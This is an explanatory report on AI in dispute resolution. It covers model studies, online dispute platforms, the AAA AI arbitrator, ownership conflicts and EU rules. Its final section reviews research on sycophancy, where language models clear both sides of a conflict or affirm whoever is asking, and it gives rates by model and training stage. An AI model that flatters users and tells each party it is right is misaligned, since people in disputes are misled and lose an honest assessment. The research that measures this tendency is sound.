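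Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added a compromise and a reframed option to 307 two-choice moral dilemmas. Humans and most of the 15 models picked the compromise more often than any other option. But on average, the models chose compromises written by GPT-5 52.1% of the time and those written by people 25.9% of the time, close to the 25% expected from random choice among four options. The two sets covered different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. The dilemmas were also conflicts between values, where a compromise is often sensible, rather than disputes in which one party had better evidence.

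The most suggestive study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), tested 12 models on cases in which two patients needed a kidney and only one was available. Patient A had no history of unhealthy behaviour, while patient B had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. The researchers tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier study.

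On a five-point scale of patient B's responsibility for the behaviour, the models averaged 4.43 and the humans 4.42. But 67.6% of the humans chose to give patient A the kidney, while most models preferred to decide at random. Extended reasoning made most models assign patient B more responsibility, yet models using it chose patient A only 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for the others. The models rated the unfairness of deciding on the basis of patient B's behaviour at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, and the humans rated it at 3.9. Models that had held patient B highly responsible usually acknowledged this in their written reasoning, then set it aside, citing fairness or equal treatment.

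A model that carried this habit into the deposit case might find that the landlord had proved only the damage to the door and still propose $1,000 because an equal division seemed fairer. But the study can't show that models do this, because a kidney can't be divided and the models chose a lottery rather than a midpoint. Hosseini and colleagues also note that people disagree about whether a patient's past behaviour should count at all, so the models may have had a good reason to ignore it. In a deposit dispute, however, responsibility for damage legally determines who pays.

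Simulated mediations could provide a better test. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 330 real Chinese civil disputes to generate more than 14,000 mediations between models. It scored the outcomes on acceptance, satisfaction, consensus and the risk of a lawsuit, and checked whether the mediator had found the disputed points and the relevant laws. A mediator could do well on all of these and still propose too little money. Since the simulation already supplies the facts and the legal rules, researchers could test for this by changing the parties' opening demands and seeing whether the proposed sum moved.

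### When compromise is justified

Some compromises follow from the merits. Suppose the landlord finds an undated photograph that may show the carpet in good condition before the tenant moved in. There is now an even chance that a judge would let the landlord keep the $1,100 for the carpet as well as the $200 for the door. The tenant would receive either $700 or $1,800, so the expected award is $1,250. With costs of $150 for each side, the settlement range is $1,100 to $1,400.

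A settlement of $1,250 is a compromise on the carpet, and it reflects the evidence better than either possible judgment would. A judge has to accept or reject the landlord's account, but a settlement can allow for doubt. The figure should depend on the evidence, so it should change if the landlord finds the date of the photograph, but not if the landlord merely demands another $1,000.

Parties who dislike risk have another reason to settle. A tenant who can't afford to end up with $700 may sensibly accept less than $1,100 for certain, and a nervous landlord may pay more than $1,400. Farber and Katz found in their work on labour disputes that arbitration encourages settlement to the extent that the parties dislike risk and are unsure what the arbitrator will do. The mediator should not exploit this by making the result sound less certain than it is. In the original case, where the landlord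 has no evidence about the carpet, inventing an even chance would lower the tenant's expectations by $550.

A party may also give up money for the sake of a relationship. If the tenant is moving to another of the landlord's apartments, or the landlord is an uncle, the tenant may prefer getting $1,500 and staying on good terms to getting $1,800 and causing resentment. That is the tenant's choice, provided the tenant knows about the $1,800. A mediator can ask how much the relationship matters but should not assume an answer and deduct $300 for it.

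Compromise can also produce gains when the parties care about different things. Negotiation researchers distinguish between dividing the value of a deal and increasing it. Yang and Nyarko tested whether a language model could help increase that value after two people had agreed on a price. Their 344 participants negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain, and 319 reached agreement. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and in confidence, and proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted.

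The order matters because a buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide this while the price is open, so that the seller can't use it to demand more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may want a quick sale too. Pairs adopted the model's proposal 87% of the time. The proposal rarely changed the price and mostly added terms the participants had not thought to include. Participants who had the model's help were also more satisfied with their agreement, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, though some of this may come from the extra attention, since the control group had no interviews.

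The parties in the deposit dispute could make similar trades. Once they have agreed on $1,800, the landlord might add a good reference, which costs nothing, and the tenant might let the landlord pay in two instalments. A mediator needs to know the parties' priorities to find such terms, so the mediators in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* could see how many points each party had given each issue.

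Yang and Nyarko's participants were negotiating a sale, so neither had a legal claim to any particular price. In a dispute, this method would keep whatever division the parties had already reached, including a bad one. If an uninformed tenant had first agreed to $1,000, the model could add the reference and the instalments. Both parties might well accept and say they were happier, but the tenant would still be $800 short.

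## Online dispute resolution tools, who runs them and the rules they face

Companies and public bodies have run software for settling disputes since the late 1990s. Some early systems did not use evidence, while others referred the parties to a person who would examine it. Several newer services use AI to read documents and assess claims. A service can send even-handed messages while its owner depends on one side for business, so people choosing a service also need to know who runs it and who pays for it.

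### Blind bidding at Cybersettle

Cybersettle opened in 1998 for insurers and claimants' lawyers. The insurer typed in an offer and the claimant's lawyer a demand, and neither saw the other's figure. If the offer came within a set margin of the demand, such as 30%, the case settled at the midpoint. Otherwise the computer reported no deal and kept both figures secret. The parties could try up to three rounds.

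Suppose the tenant and landlord in the deposit case had used this method. The tenant, tired of waiting, enters $1,400, and the landlord enters $1,000. With a 30% margin, the offer has to be at least 70% of the demand, or $980, so the case settles at $1,200. If the tenant had entered $1,500, the minimum offer would have been $1,050, so the round would have failed and neither party would have learned how close they were.

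This calculation does not consider the door or the carpet. Like taking the midpoint, the method rewards exaggeration, though the margin limits the reward because a party who exaggerates too much gets no deal.

Evidence can still influence the result through the bids. An insurer's claims handler and an injury lawyer have both seen hundreds of similar claims, so each bids with a fair idea of what a court would award. The tenant who enters $1,400 may not know that a judge would probably order $1,800. Blind bidding therefore suits disputes between professionals, who were Cybersettle's main customers, much better than disputes between a tenant and a landlord.

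Companies still use the method. *(A)I rest my case* (Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed, 2026) describes platforms that take each party's confidential position and look for an overlap, so that a company can explore a settlement without revealing its limit. This helps when the parties haven't settled because they don't want to reveal their limits, but not when a party has misjudged their own case.

### Standard complaints at eBay

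In 1999, Ethan Katsh and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts ran a trial for eBay in which a mediator dealt with complaints by email. About 200 arrived in two weeks. eBay was growing too fast for this approach to work on a larger scale, and it later used SquareTrade, a start-up, to handle disputes between buyers and sellers until 2008.

Buyers using SquareTrade's software chose the type of problem from a list, such as goods that never arrived or did not match their description, and then picked from a list of common solutions, such as a refund or a replacement. The seller replied in the same way. If they could not agree, they could pay a small fee for a human mediator. The lists made it harder to send insults and easier to see what the other person wanted, but the software did not determine who was right.

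eBay later took over the work itself and began deciding some cases under its buyer protection policy. When a buyer reports that a parcel never arrived, the seller has to provide tracking details that show delivery or give a refund. In effect, this is a rule about the burden of proof, and a computer can apply it without understanding a word of the quarrel. At its peak, the system processed about 60 million disputes a year, which Duncan and colleagues point out was more than the civil courts of the United States handled. Colin Rule, who ran it for eBay and PayPal, put the share that ended without any human involvement at about 90%.

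Sorting complaints works when the same few recur and one document nearly settles each. Even then it can go wrong, since a tracking number proves that a parcel arrived but not that it contained a camera. A claim about a worn carpet is harder to sort because it depends on the carpet's age, its earlier condition and what counts as ordinary wear.

### Preferences at Smartsettle

The Canadian engineer Ernest Thiessen developed Smartsettle, software in which each party privately entered how much each issue mattered to them and what trades they would accept. Once the parties had a tentative deal, the software searched for another that both would like better.

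In a simplified example, two partners are closing a gardening business that owns a van and a customer list. Each divides 100 points between the two assets to show how much they want each one. The first gives the van 70 points and the list 30, and the second gives the van 40 and the list 60. If they sell both and share the money equally, each gets half of what they want, or 50 points. If the first takes the van and the second takes the list, they get 70 and 60 points. The software can propose this division without showing either partner the other's points.

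The software would propose the same swap even if the second partner had bought the van with their own savings. The points record what people want, so any difference in what they are entitled to has to be accounted for elsewhere, for instance in the deal they bring to the software.

### Information first in British Columbia

The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, a public body, opened in 2016 for disputes in apartment buildings with shared ownership and began taking small claims in 2017. The process starts with the Solution Explorer, a free online guide where people answer questions about their problem and get a plain-language explanation of the relevant law, along with template letters that may resolve the dispute. Someone who still wants to claim files an application, and the parties can negotiate directly. If that fails, a staff member tries to help them agree. If they still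 can't agree, a tribunal member reads the evidence and issues a decision with reasons, which the winner can enforce like a court order.

Unlike the three commercial systems, the tribunal deals with the merits before and after the bargaining. A claimant learns the rules before hearing any offer, and both parties know that someone will examine the evidence if they don't settle. The province sends rental deposit disputes to a different body, but the tenant in the deposit case would learn from a similar guide that the landlord has to prove the damage, and would then be unlikely to accept $1,000.

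### Why the EU closed its platform

The European Union opened its own online platform to consumers in February 2016. The platform forwarded a consumer's complaint to the trader but did not judge or mediate the dispute. The two sides then had 30 days to agree on an approved dispute resolution body. If the trader did not reply, the case ended.

The platform stopped accepting complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July under Regulation 2024/3228. According to the regulation, two to three million people visited the site each year, but only about 2% of complaints got a positive response from the trader. Dispute resolution bodies across the EU therefore received only around 200 cases a year through it, which lawmakers decided was too few to justify the cost.

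A trader with a weak case had little reason to reply. In British Columbia, a business that ignores a claim risks losing by default. Software that needs both sides' consent will often fail when one side has a much weaker case, because that side does better by staying away.

### Technology as a fourth party

Katsh and Janet Rifkin introduced the idea of technology as a "fourth party" in their 2001 book on online dispute resolution. They wanted designers to treat it as a participant with its own effect on the dispute, not just a channel for messages. Technology mostly assists human staff at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, while Cybersettle's software handled a whole round by itself.

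This idea explains why a system's design is never neutral between its users. An online form for the deposit case could be written in two ways. In one version, the tenant has to answer the question "Why should you get your deposit back?" In the other, the landlord has to upload a photograph and a bill for each deduction. The first version makes the tenant argue for money that already belongs to them, while the second puts the burden on the landlord, as the law does, even though both are worded politely and without taking a side.

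Other design choices have similar effects. A 48-hour reply deadline is easy for a company with office staff to meet but hard for a tenant who works nights. If "split the disputed amount" appears first in a list of solutions, more people will probably choose it. Replacing the list with a blank box isn't neutral either, because it helps whoever writes better.

Every design affects the parties, so designers need a basis other than neutrality for choosing one. One basis is the law that would decide the dispute. In a deposit dispute, a form that requires bills from the landlord is harder on landlords than a blank box, but only because a court would require the same evidence. A short deadline favours people with office staff, and no rule about deposits supports that advantage, so the designer should set a deadline that people with and without staff can meet.

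### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator that assesses the merits of disputes directly. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) says it was trained on the association's own construction awards and refined with examples labelled by experts. At first, it handled only two-party construction disputes that could be decided from documents. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that the documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on a witness's credibility. The service has since opened to commercial disputes too.

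The process follows the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026). Both parties must agree to use it, and the claimant pays $2,500, which is more than the deposit in the tenant's case. The claimant submits arguments and evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. The AI then summarises the parties' claims, evidence and legal authorities. Each party can check and comment on these summaries before the case goes further.

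Next, the AI analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, may edit or rewrite any part of it, and signs the final award. The AI selects this arbitrator from the association's roster. If a party objects to the choice, the association removes the arbitrator and the AI selects another.

Mayer Brown reports that people often feel a judge or arbitrator did not understand their evidence or arguments. Checking the summaries lets them correct a misunderstanding while it can still affect the result. In a dispute like the deposit case, the landlord could point out that the summary left out the carpenter's invoice.

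But a summary can describe every document accurately and still lead to a bad assessment. The AI might list the door invoice and note that there is no carpet bill, then treat the two claims as equally strong. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so only the human arbitrator could catch that mistake. The arbitrator normally must issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

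Under the association's rules, the parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", but the association stresses on its website that the AI does not decide cases on its own. Both can be true if the human arbitrator examines the evidence and doesn't just approve the AI's draft. Parties who see only the final award cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed.

Courts have begun to face this question in ordinary arbitrations. In June 2026, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discussed a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI, and questioned how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without obvious errors, such as invented cases. An American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, raised the related question of whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has handed the job to the AI, according to Bloomberg Government's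 *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Parties who choose the AI arbitrator have agreed to AI drafting, which weakens that complaint, but they were also promised a human decision.

Software faults can also affect the two sides differently. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 list a known problem in which a page of case highlights may wrongly show that the claimant submitted no position statement. An arbitrator who believed this might think the claimant had presented no argument. No equivalent fault affects respondents. The association asks users who notice the problem to contact it so it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything. The same update fixed a fault that had made awards binding by default, so users now have to choose between a binding and a non-binding award themselves.

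There is little evidence yet about the quality of the results. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association advertises cases that finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but these figures don't measure whether the awards follow the evidence. The association gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, where it attributed them to early testing.

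### Tools for one side and tools for both

The American Arbitration Association also sells a tool that only one party uses. Its Resolution Simulator, launched in March 2026, applies the AI arbitrator's reasoning to whatever that party uploads and produces a non-binding simulated decision without a human arbitrator. The association's *Resolution Simulator* page calls the tool "Neutral by Design" because the user submits both sides' arguments.

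This is a weak guarantee of neutrality. A landlord using such a tool would write the tenant's argument or choose which of the tenant's letters to include. Without meaning to cheat, the landlord might leave out the tenant's point that the carpet was already old. The tool could then weigh the submissions fairly and still reach the wrong result. In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association itself warns against confusing the simulator with the arbitrator, since the simulator helps one party plan and the arbitrator resolves a dispute between two parties.

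Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* compares the simulator with SCC Express, a service from the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's arbitration institute. In SCC Express, both parties agree to the process, and the institute appoints a human expert who hears from each side and gives a reasoned assessment within 21 days. The parties can agree to make it binding. The expert costs more than software, but a party can challenge the expert for bias. The simulator is faster, but it may reinforce its user's own account. The user can also use its answer to press an opponent to settle, even though the opponent never had a chance to correct it.

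Other companies openly serve one side. Reso, which launched in New Zealand in September 2026, assesses workplace disputes for managers and human resources teams, suggests next steps and drafts their messages. Its co-founder James Wollerman describes the aim as giving employers "a clear, upfront view of their legal position" (Lagonsin, 2026, *Reso launches AI dispute platform for New Zealand HR*). The company limits the system to New Zealand employment law and checks citations against the original judgments.

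This is acceptable, since an employer may take advice just as an employee may. An accurate assessment could even help an employee with a strong claim, because the employer would learn early that it should settle. It would be a problem if the employer forwarded Reso's assessment to the employee as the view of a neutral system, because the employee could not know which documents the employer had uploaded. Reso describes itself as a dispute assessment platform, and an employee could not tell from that description which side it was advising.

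ClaimResolver does a similar job for the other side. Mazi (2026) presents it as a self-help tool for organising evidence, writing demand letters and preparing for small claims court. If the tenant in the deposit case used it and the landlord used something like Reso, each would have an adviser, but they would still have no mediator.

Some newer services invite both parties. Resolution.inc, which launched on 4 December 2026, aims to help businesses, customers and AI agents settle disputes by mutual agreement and mediation, according to *Resolution.inc Announces Launch of AI-Powered Dispute Resolution Platform* (2026). In Australia, amica provides AI-supported negotiation for separating couples, and Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite it as an example of AI taking on the fourth party's work. Jupitice, an Indian company, combines software with more than 3,000 human arbitrators and conciliators.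 It reports resolving over 116,000 cases "for clients" in a paid announcement in Business Standard, *Jupitice's AI-powered ODR Platform Crosses 1.16 Lakh Resolved Disputes, 80,000+ Hearings* (2026). That figure doesn't show how often the stronger claim won.

Claudius ADR, an experimental service, proposes one settlement figure to both sides. Its creator describes the method in Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* A language model summarises the dispute, lists the possible results at trial, estimates how likely each is, and calculates an expected value before suggesting a sum. That order is sound because it bases the figure on the merits rather than the parties' demands.

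In a test on twelve past disputes, every figure the model suggested was within 10% of the actual settlement. The creator had carefully adjusted the instructions before getting it and did not report a test on fresh cases, so the result is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Matching settlements also does not show that the model estimated the merits, as its method was supposed to do. If a rich company had worn down a poorer opponent, a model that matched their settlement would have reproduced the effect of the company's power.

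### The National Arbitration Forum

The collapse of the National Arbitration Forum, an American arbitration company, shows why people should ask who is behind a dispute resolution service. In the 2000s, the Forum handled a very large number of consumer cases, mostly claims by credit card companies and debt collectors. The companies named the Forum in their contracts, so customers who fell behind on payments had little choice about who would hear the dispute.

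In July 2009, Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued the Forum for misleading consumers about its independence. Her complaint alleged that a group of investment funds had stakes in both the Forum and a major debt collection business. The Forum had processed about 214,000 consumer debt claims in 2006, and law firms linked to the debt collection business had filed nearly 60% of them. Within days of the lawsuit, the Forum agreed to stop taking consumer cases nationwide, without admitting wrongdoing.

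Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found in 2007 that companies had won 94% of the Forum's California cases that an arbitrator decided. This figure alone doesn't prove bias, because many people who fall behind on a credit card do owe the money, and many never respond to the claim. A fair arbitrator could therefore rule for the company nearly every time.

Through the ownership links, people with an interest in debt collection also had an interest in the Forum. Nobody could therefore safely assume that the 94% reflected the merits of the cases, as it might have if the Forum had been independent. An outsider could not have settled the question by reading the Forum's letters to consumers, however neutral the wording.

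Repeat business can put pressure on arbitrators to favor a company even without shared ownership. Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor who arbitrated for the Forum, said that a credit card company had her removed from its other cases after she ruled for a consumer. The consumer, unlike the company, would probably never need an arbitrator again. Alexander Colvin's research on employment arbitration also found that employees do worse against employers who arbitrate often. Experience may explain part of this gap, since a large employer can settle strong claims and arbitrate only weak ones.

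### Who pays, who returns and who sees the data

The organisation that owns an AI arbitrator may want more work from a bank, even though the AI has no career of its own that would lead it to favour the bank. The organisation chooses the training data, sets the instructions and decides which complaints lead to changes. If a bank threatened to leave over a run of losses, the organisation could change the instructions for every later case at once, whereas a human arbitrator who gave in to the same pressure would affect only their own cases.

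The American Arbitration Association is a not-for-profit body, and nothing suggests that it has links like the Forum's, but it depends on repeat customers. When its chief operating officer, Frank Rossi, doubted the AI arbitrator, interest from "long-standing customers" helped change his mind, according to the association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*. Asking customers what they want is ordinary business. But smaller companies and people without lawyers make up nearly 40% of the association's commercial and construction cases, according to its *Faster. Better. Smarter*, and they are less likely to be long-standing customers.

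The current opt-in rule protects both sides because either can refuse the AI arbitrator once a dispute has begun, unless they have already agreed to it. Bloomberg Government reports that the association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes. The protection would be weaker in those disputes. A customer who clicks "accept" on a company's terms may agree to AI arbitration without noticing. The company would then have chosen the forum and would use it many times, while the customer would probably use it once.

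Consumers are challenging the association's position in that market. Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed* reports that in November 2026 the association asked a federal court in Arizona to dismiss a proposed class action accusing it of monopolising consumer arbitration. The association argues that the plaintiffs want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into. The suit is about competition rather than biased decisions, but repeat customers are powerful partly because consumers can't choose another provider.

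The Resolution Simulator could give a repeat customer another advantage. It uses the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator, so a company could run a dispute through it several times, find the most persuasive way to present its documents, and file that version in a real case. The association suggests "testing strategies" as one use. Lawyers have always rehearsed arguments, but rehearsing with a near copy of the system that will draft the award is new. The opponent may buy the simulator too, but a company with many similar disputes gains more from it than someone with one.

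A platform that handles thousands of deposit disputes can learn how long tenants usually hold out and what they accept. If it shared that information with a large landlord, the landlord would know when to stop conceding. The platform could do this without revealing what any tenant had said in a private session, so a promise to keep individual cases confidential would not be enough. The operator would also have to promise not to sell or share patterns drawn from those cases.

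### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for AI systems that it classes as "high-risk" and lists their uses in Annex III. Point 8 covers systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to particular facts, as well as systems meant for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61, an explanatory passage in the Act, limits the coverage of alternative dispute resolution to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.

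An AI that drafts arbitration awards in the EU would very probably fall under point 8. Blind bidding software probably would not, because it never interprets facts or law. AI mediation is harder to classify. A mediator cannot impose an outcome, but a settlement is usually a binding contract, so an AI that assessed the claims and proposed a sum might be covered. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and a tool that just sorted documents by date could qualify for that exemption.

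The rule depends on what the provider intends the system for, so it is less likely to cover general chatbots. A tenant and landlord who paste their quarrel into ChatGPT are using a product that its developer did not build for dispute resolution bodies. The rule would also fit services like Reso poorly, because they advise an employer rather than assist a judge or mediator.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep records, and design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

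The Act would have done little about a company like the National Arbitration Forum, because it regulates how a provider builds and monitors a system and has no rule against a debt collector's investors owning the arbitration service. The EU's 2013 directive on consumer dispute resolution is more relevant to ownership and pay. It requires the people in charge of an approved procedure to be independent and impartial, and forbids tying their pay to the outcome. Extra safeguards apply if a single trader employs or pays them. A provider of AI dispute resolution may therefore have to satisfy the Act for its software and the directive for its organisation.

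### What ODR standards require

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, published its non-binding *Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* in 2016. The notes recommend that the organisation running a platform adopt a code of ethics for its neutrals, set policies for handling conflicts of interest, and disclose any relationship with a particular vendor. A buyer would then learn, for example, that the seller helps fund the platform.

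The standards of the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution and the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution are also voluntary. They require providers to treat participants without bias and to disclose conflicts of interest before the process starts. The duty extends to system administrators, which makes sense because an administrator may have more influence over the result than the named mediator. Providers should also try not to reproduce people's offline disadvantages online.

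Disclosure helps only if someone can use it. A tenant who learns that the landlord's trade association pays for a platform can refuse to use it, but a consumer whose contract requires a particular provider can't. California partly addresses this by requiring private arbitration companies to publish data on their consumer cases, including who won and how often each business has used them. Public Citizen used such data for its report on the Forum. Outsiders could use similar figures for AI services to compare results for repeat and one-time users, but they would need to examine the evidence in a sample of cases to learn whether a gap was justified.

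## Language models that side with whoever is asking

A dispute service can be independent of both parties and still run on a language model that agrees with whichever of them is typing. This tendency to affirm the user, regardless of the merits, is called sycophancy. Researchers first studied it with factual questions, where a model might accept a user's easily checked claim that Nice is the capital of France. Sycophancy is harder to notice when a user describes a quarrel and asks who was in the wrong, because the model has only that user's account and the answer can't be looked up.

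*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy in personal matters using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A sycophantic model protects the user's face too much. It may comfort a user who has behaved badly, avoid giving a clear answer, or accept a doubtful description of events. Most importantly for mediation, it may take the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

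### The party-swap test

Suppose the tenant in the deposit case tells a chatbot that the landlord kept $1,100 for a new carpet without a photograph or a bill. The tenant says the old carpet was worn, mentions that the landlord blames the tenant for ruining it, and asks, "Am I wrong to want the $1,100 back?" In a separate conversation, the landlord writes that the tenant ruined the carpet and that a new one costs $1,100. The landlord admits having no photograph or bill, mentions that the tenant calls the damage ordinary wear, and asks, "Am I wrong to keep the $1,100?"

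Both messages contain the same facts, so both answers should favor the same party. On this evidence, the model should answer no to the tenant and yes to the landlord. If it answers no to both, it fails the party-swap test, which presents a model with the same dispute from each side and checks whether its verdict stays the same. A model that always backed landlords would pass, although it would be wrong about the carpet both times. The test shows only whether the verdict depends on who is asking, so the verdict must also be checked against the evidence.

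Telling both parties that they are right is a harder failure to detect than proposing $1,000. The tenant can see the false balance in the $1,000 reply and object to it. A model that fails the party-swap test sides with whichever party is asking. The tenant's conversation looks faultless because the tenant does have the better claim to the carpet money. The landlord's conversation wrongly favors the landlord, who has no reason to complain. Only someone who reads both conversations can see that the model has treated the two claims as equally good, and usually nobody outside the company that runs the model can do that.

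### Verdicts from a Reddit forum

To run the test on a large scale, researchers need many conflicts in which someone has already decided who was at fault. They have taken these conflicts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is an early version of the ELEPHANT research that did not yet swap the parties. It gave eight models posts by people whom the forum had judged at fault, and on average the models cleared the poster in 42% of cases. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, called the intention to clean up commendable.

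That 42% is hard to interpret, because a model might clear the poster out of flattery or because it has a more relaxed standard about litter. The 2026 version separates the two explanations. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. A model whose standards differ from the forum's might back the other person, but it should still back only one of the two. The researchers told each model to reply with one of two verdicts, at fault or not at fault, and calculated:

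both-cleared rate = pairs in which the model cleared both people ÷ all pairs

The average rate across 11 models was 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rates, at 15%, followed by GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%. A small Llama model from Meta had the highest rate, at 68%.

These verdicts understate the problem for some models. When GPT-5 could write a full answer, it accepted both people's descriptions of the conflict in 81% of pairs. A model like this might tell the landlord that the deduction was wrong and still write as though the tenant had ruined the carpet.

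A low both-cleared rate is also weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. A model that decided each verdict by coin toss would clear both people in about a quarter of pairs, and a model that blamed everybody would have a rate of zero. Researchers would also need to report how often a model blames both people.

When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less affirming where appropriate, the models tended to apply the instruction either to nearly every case or to almost none. In a dispute, a model that applied it to nearly every case would just criticize whoever was asking instead of flattering them. Further training worked better, but the best of four models they trained towards particular values still cleared both people in 23% of pairs.

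### Doubts about the forum as a standard

Forum users hear only the poster's account, so they can be wrong about what happened. They also judge manners and morals, which may differ from legal rights. For example, they might well condemn a landlord for charging a tenant $200 for a door after ten years of on-time rent, even though the law allows the charge. *ELEPHANT* also acknowledges that the verdicts reflect the views of Reddit users and, more broadly, Western and American norms.

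The party-swap test depends less on the forum, because it measures only whether a model contradicts itself. But the researchers still relied on the forum to choose conflicts with one clear wrongdoer, and some of the forum's judgments are debatable. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives an example in which a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out with colleagues. A model that cleared both would count as sycophantic, but a sensible person might also think that neither had done anything terrible. The instructions did not allow that answer, so a model could express that view only by clearing both.

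In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details. If a retelling leaves out the worst thing a person did, clearing that person may be reasonable. When Wang used only the pairs with faithful retellings, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. A fair version of the deposit test would likewise have to mention the missing carpet bill in both messages.

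### Newer models and the apps people use

Most researchers test models through an application programming interface (API), which is meant for software developers. People in disputes mostly use the apps and websites, where companies add their own instructions and other features. Klem and Peters gave 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs to four newer models both ways, using each model's default settings in the API. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

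| Developer | Both-cleared rate in *ELEPHANT* | Newer model, API | Newer model, consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 40%, GPT-5 22% | ChatGPT-5.3 20% | 45% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 22% | 38% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 15% | Gemini 3 Flash 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 65% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 82% | 43% |

When tested through developer access, OpenAI's models improved a lot between GPT-4o and GPT-5 but hardly at all afterwards. Google's improved slightly, while Anthropic's and DeepSeek's got worse. The comparison is rough because the second study used a sample of the pairs and the models sometimes differ in size or price. Reasoning before answering may help. Wang found a rate of 49% for DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning first, and 66% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not.

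The app results matter more to a tenant and a landlord than the API results. ChatGPT cleared both people more than twice as often in the app as through the API, and Claude and Gemini also cleared both much more often in the app. Klem and Peters suggest that companies' instructions to be warm and supportive may be responsible, but their study could not isolate the cause. DeepSeek cleared both people less often in the app. Klem and Peters speculate that its app reflects a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but this is unconvincing because the same company's model cleared both people in 82% of pairs through the API.

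Chance does not explain these gaps. Klem and Peters ran every pair three times in the apps, and in 91% of cases all three runs gave the same result on whether the model had cleared both people. The both-cleared rate counts the models' own verdicts, so it doesn't depend on an AI grader. An AI grader scored the measures of comforting language, and when two human readers agreed on a verdict, the grader matched it only 64% to 73% of the time.

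The answers date from April and May 2026. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as its default model during those weeks, so anyone choosing a model for mediation should run the test again on the current version, in the form the parties will use.

### Where in training the tendency appears

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it in two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example questions and answers. In preference training, it learns to produce answers that people or other models rate more highly. Many researchers blame preference training for models' tendency to side with whoever is asking, because people like to hear that they are right. *ELEPHANT* supports this view with evidence that the preferred answers in such training data are more comforting and less direct than the rejected ones.

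*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published a copy from each stage. The study ran the party-swap test on all 1,591 pairs.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71% | 47% | 61% |
| OLMo 3 | 81% | 88% | 88% |
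| Tülu 3 | 98% | 99% | 100% |

All three models already cleared both people in most pairs before preference training, which then lowered SmolLM3's rate and raised the other two models' rates only a little. The copies from before fine-tuning can't show when the tendency started, because they gave almost the same verdict whatever the post described. SmolLM3's copy blamed nearly everyone, and OLMo 3's cleared nearly everyone. The finished Tülu 3 even cleared 99% of the posters whom the forum had judged at fault, so its verdict may also have little to do with the story.

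A measure of comforting language shows the change more clearly. When the forum had judged a poster at fault, between 14% and 20% of the pre-trained models' coherent answers comforted the poster. After supervised fine-tuning, between 59% and 74% did. Preference training then reduced the share in two models and raised it in OLMo 3. Across three different tests of sycophancy, each model's score after fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

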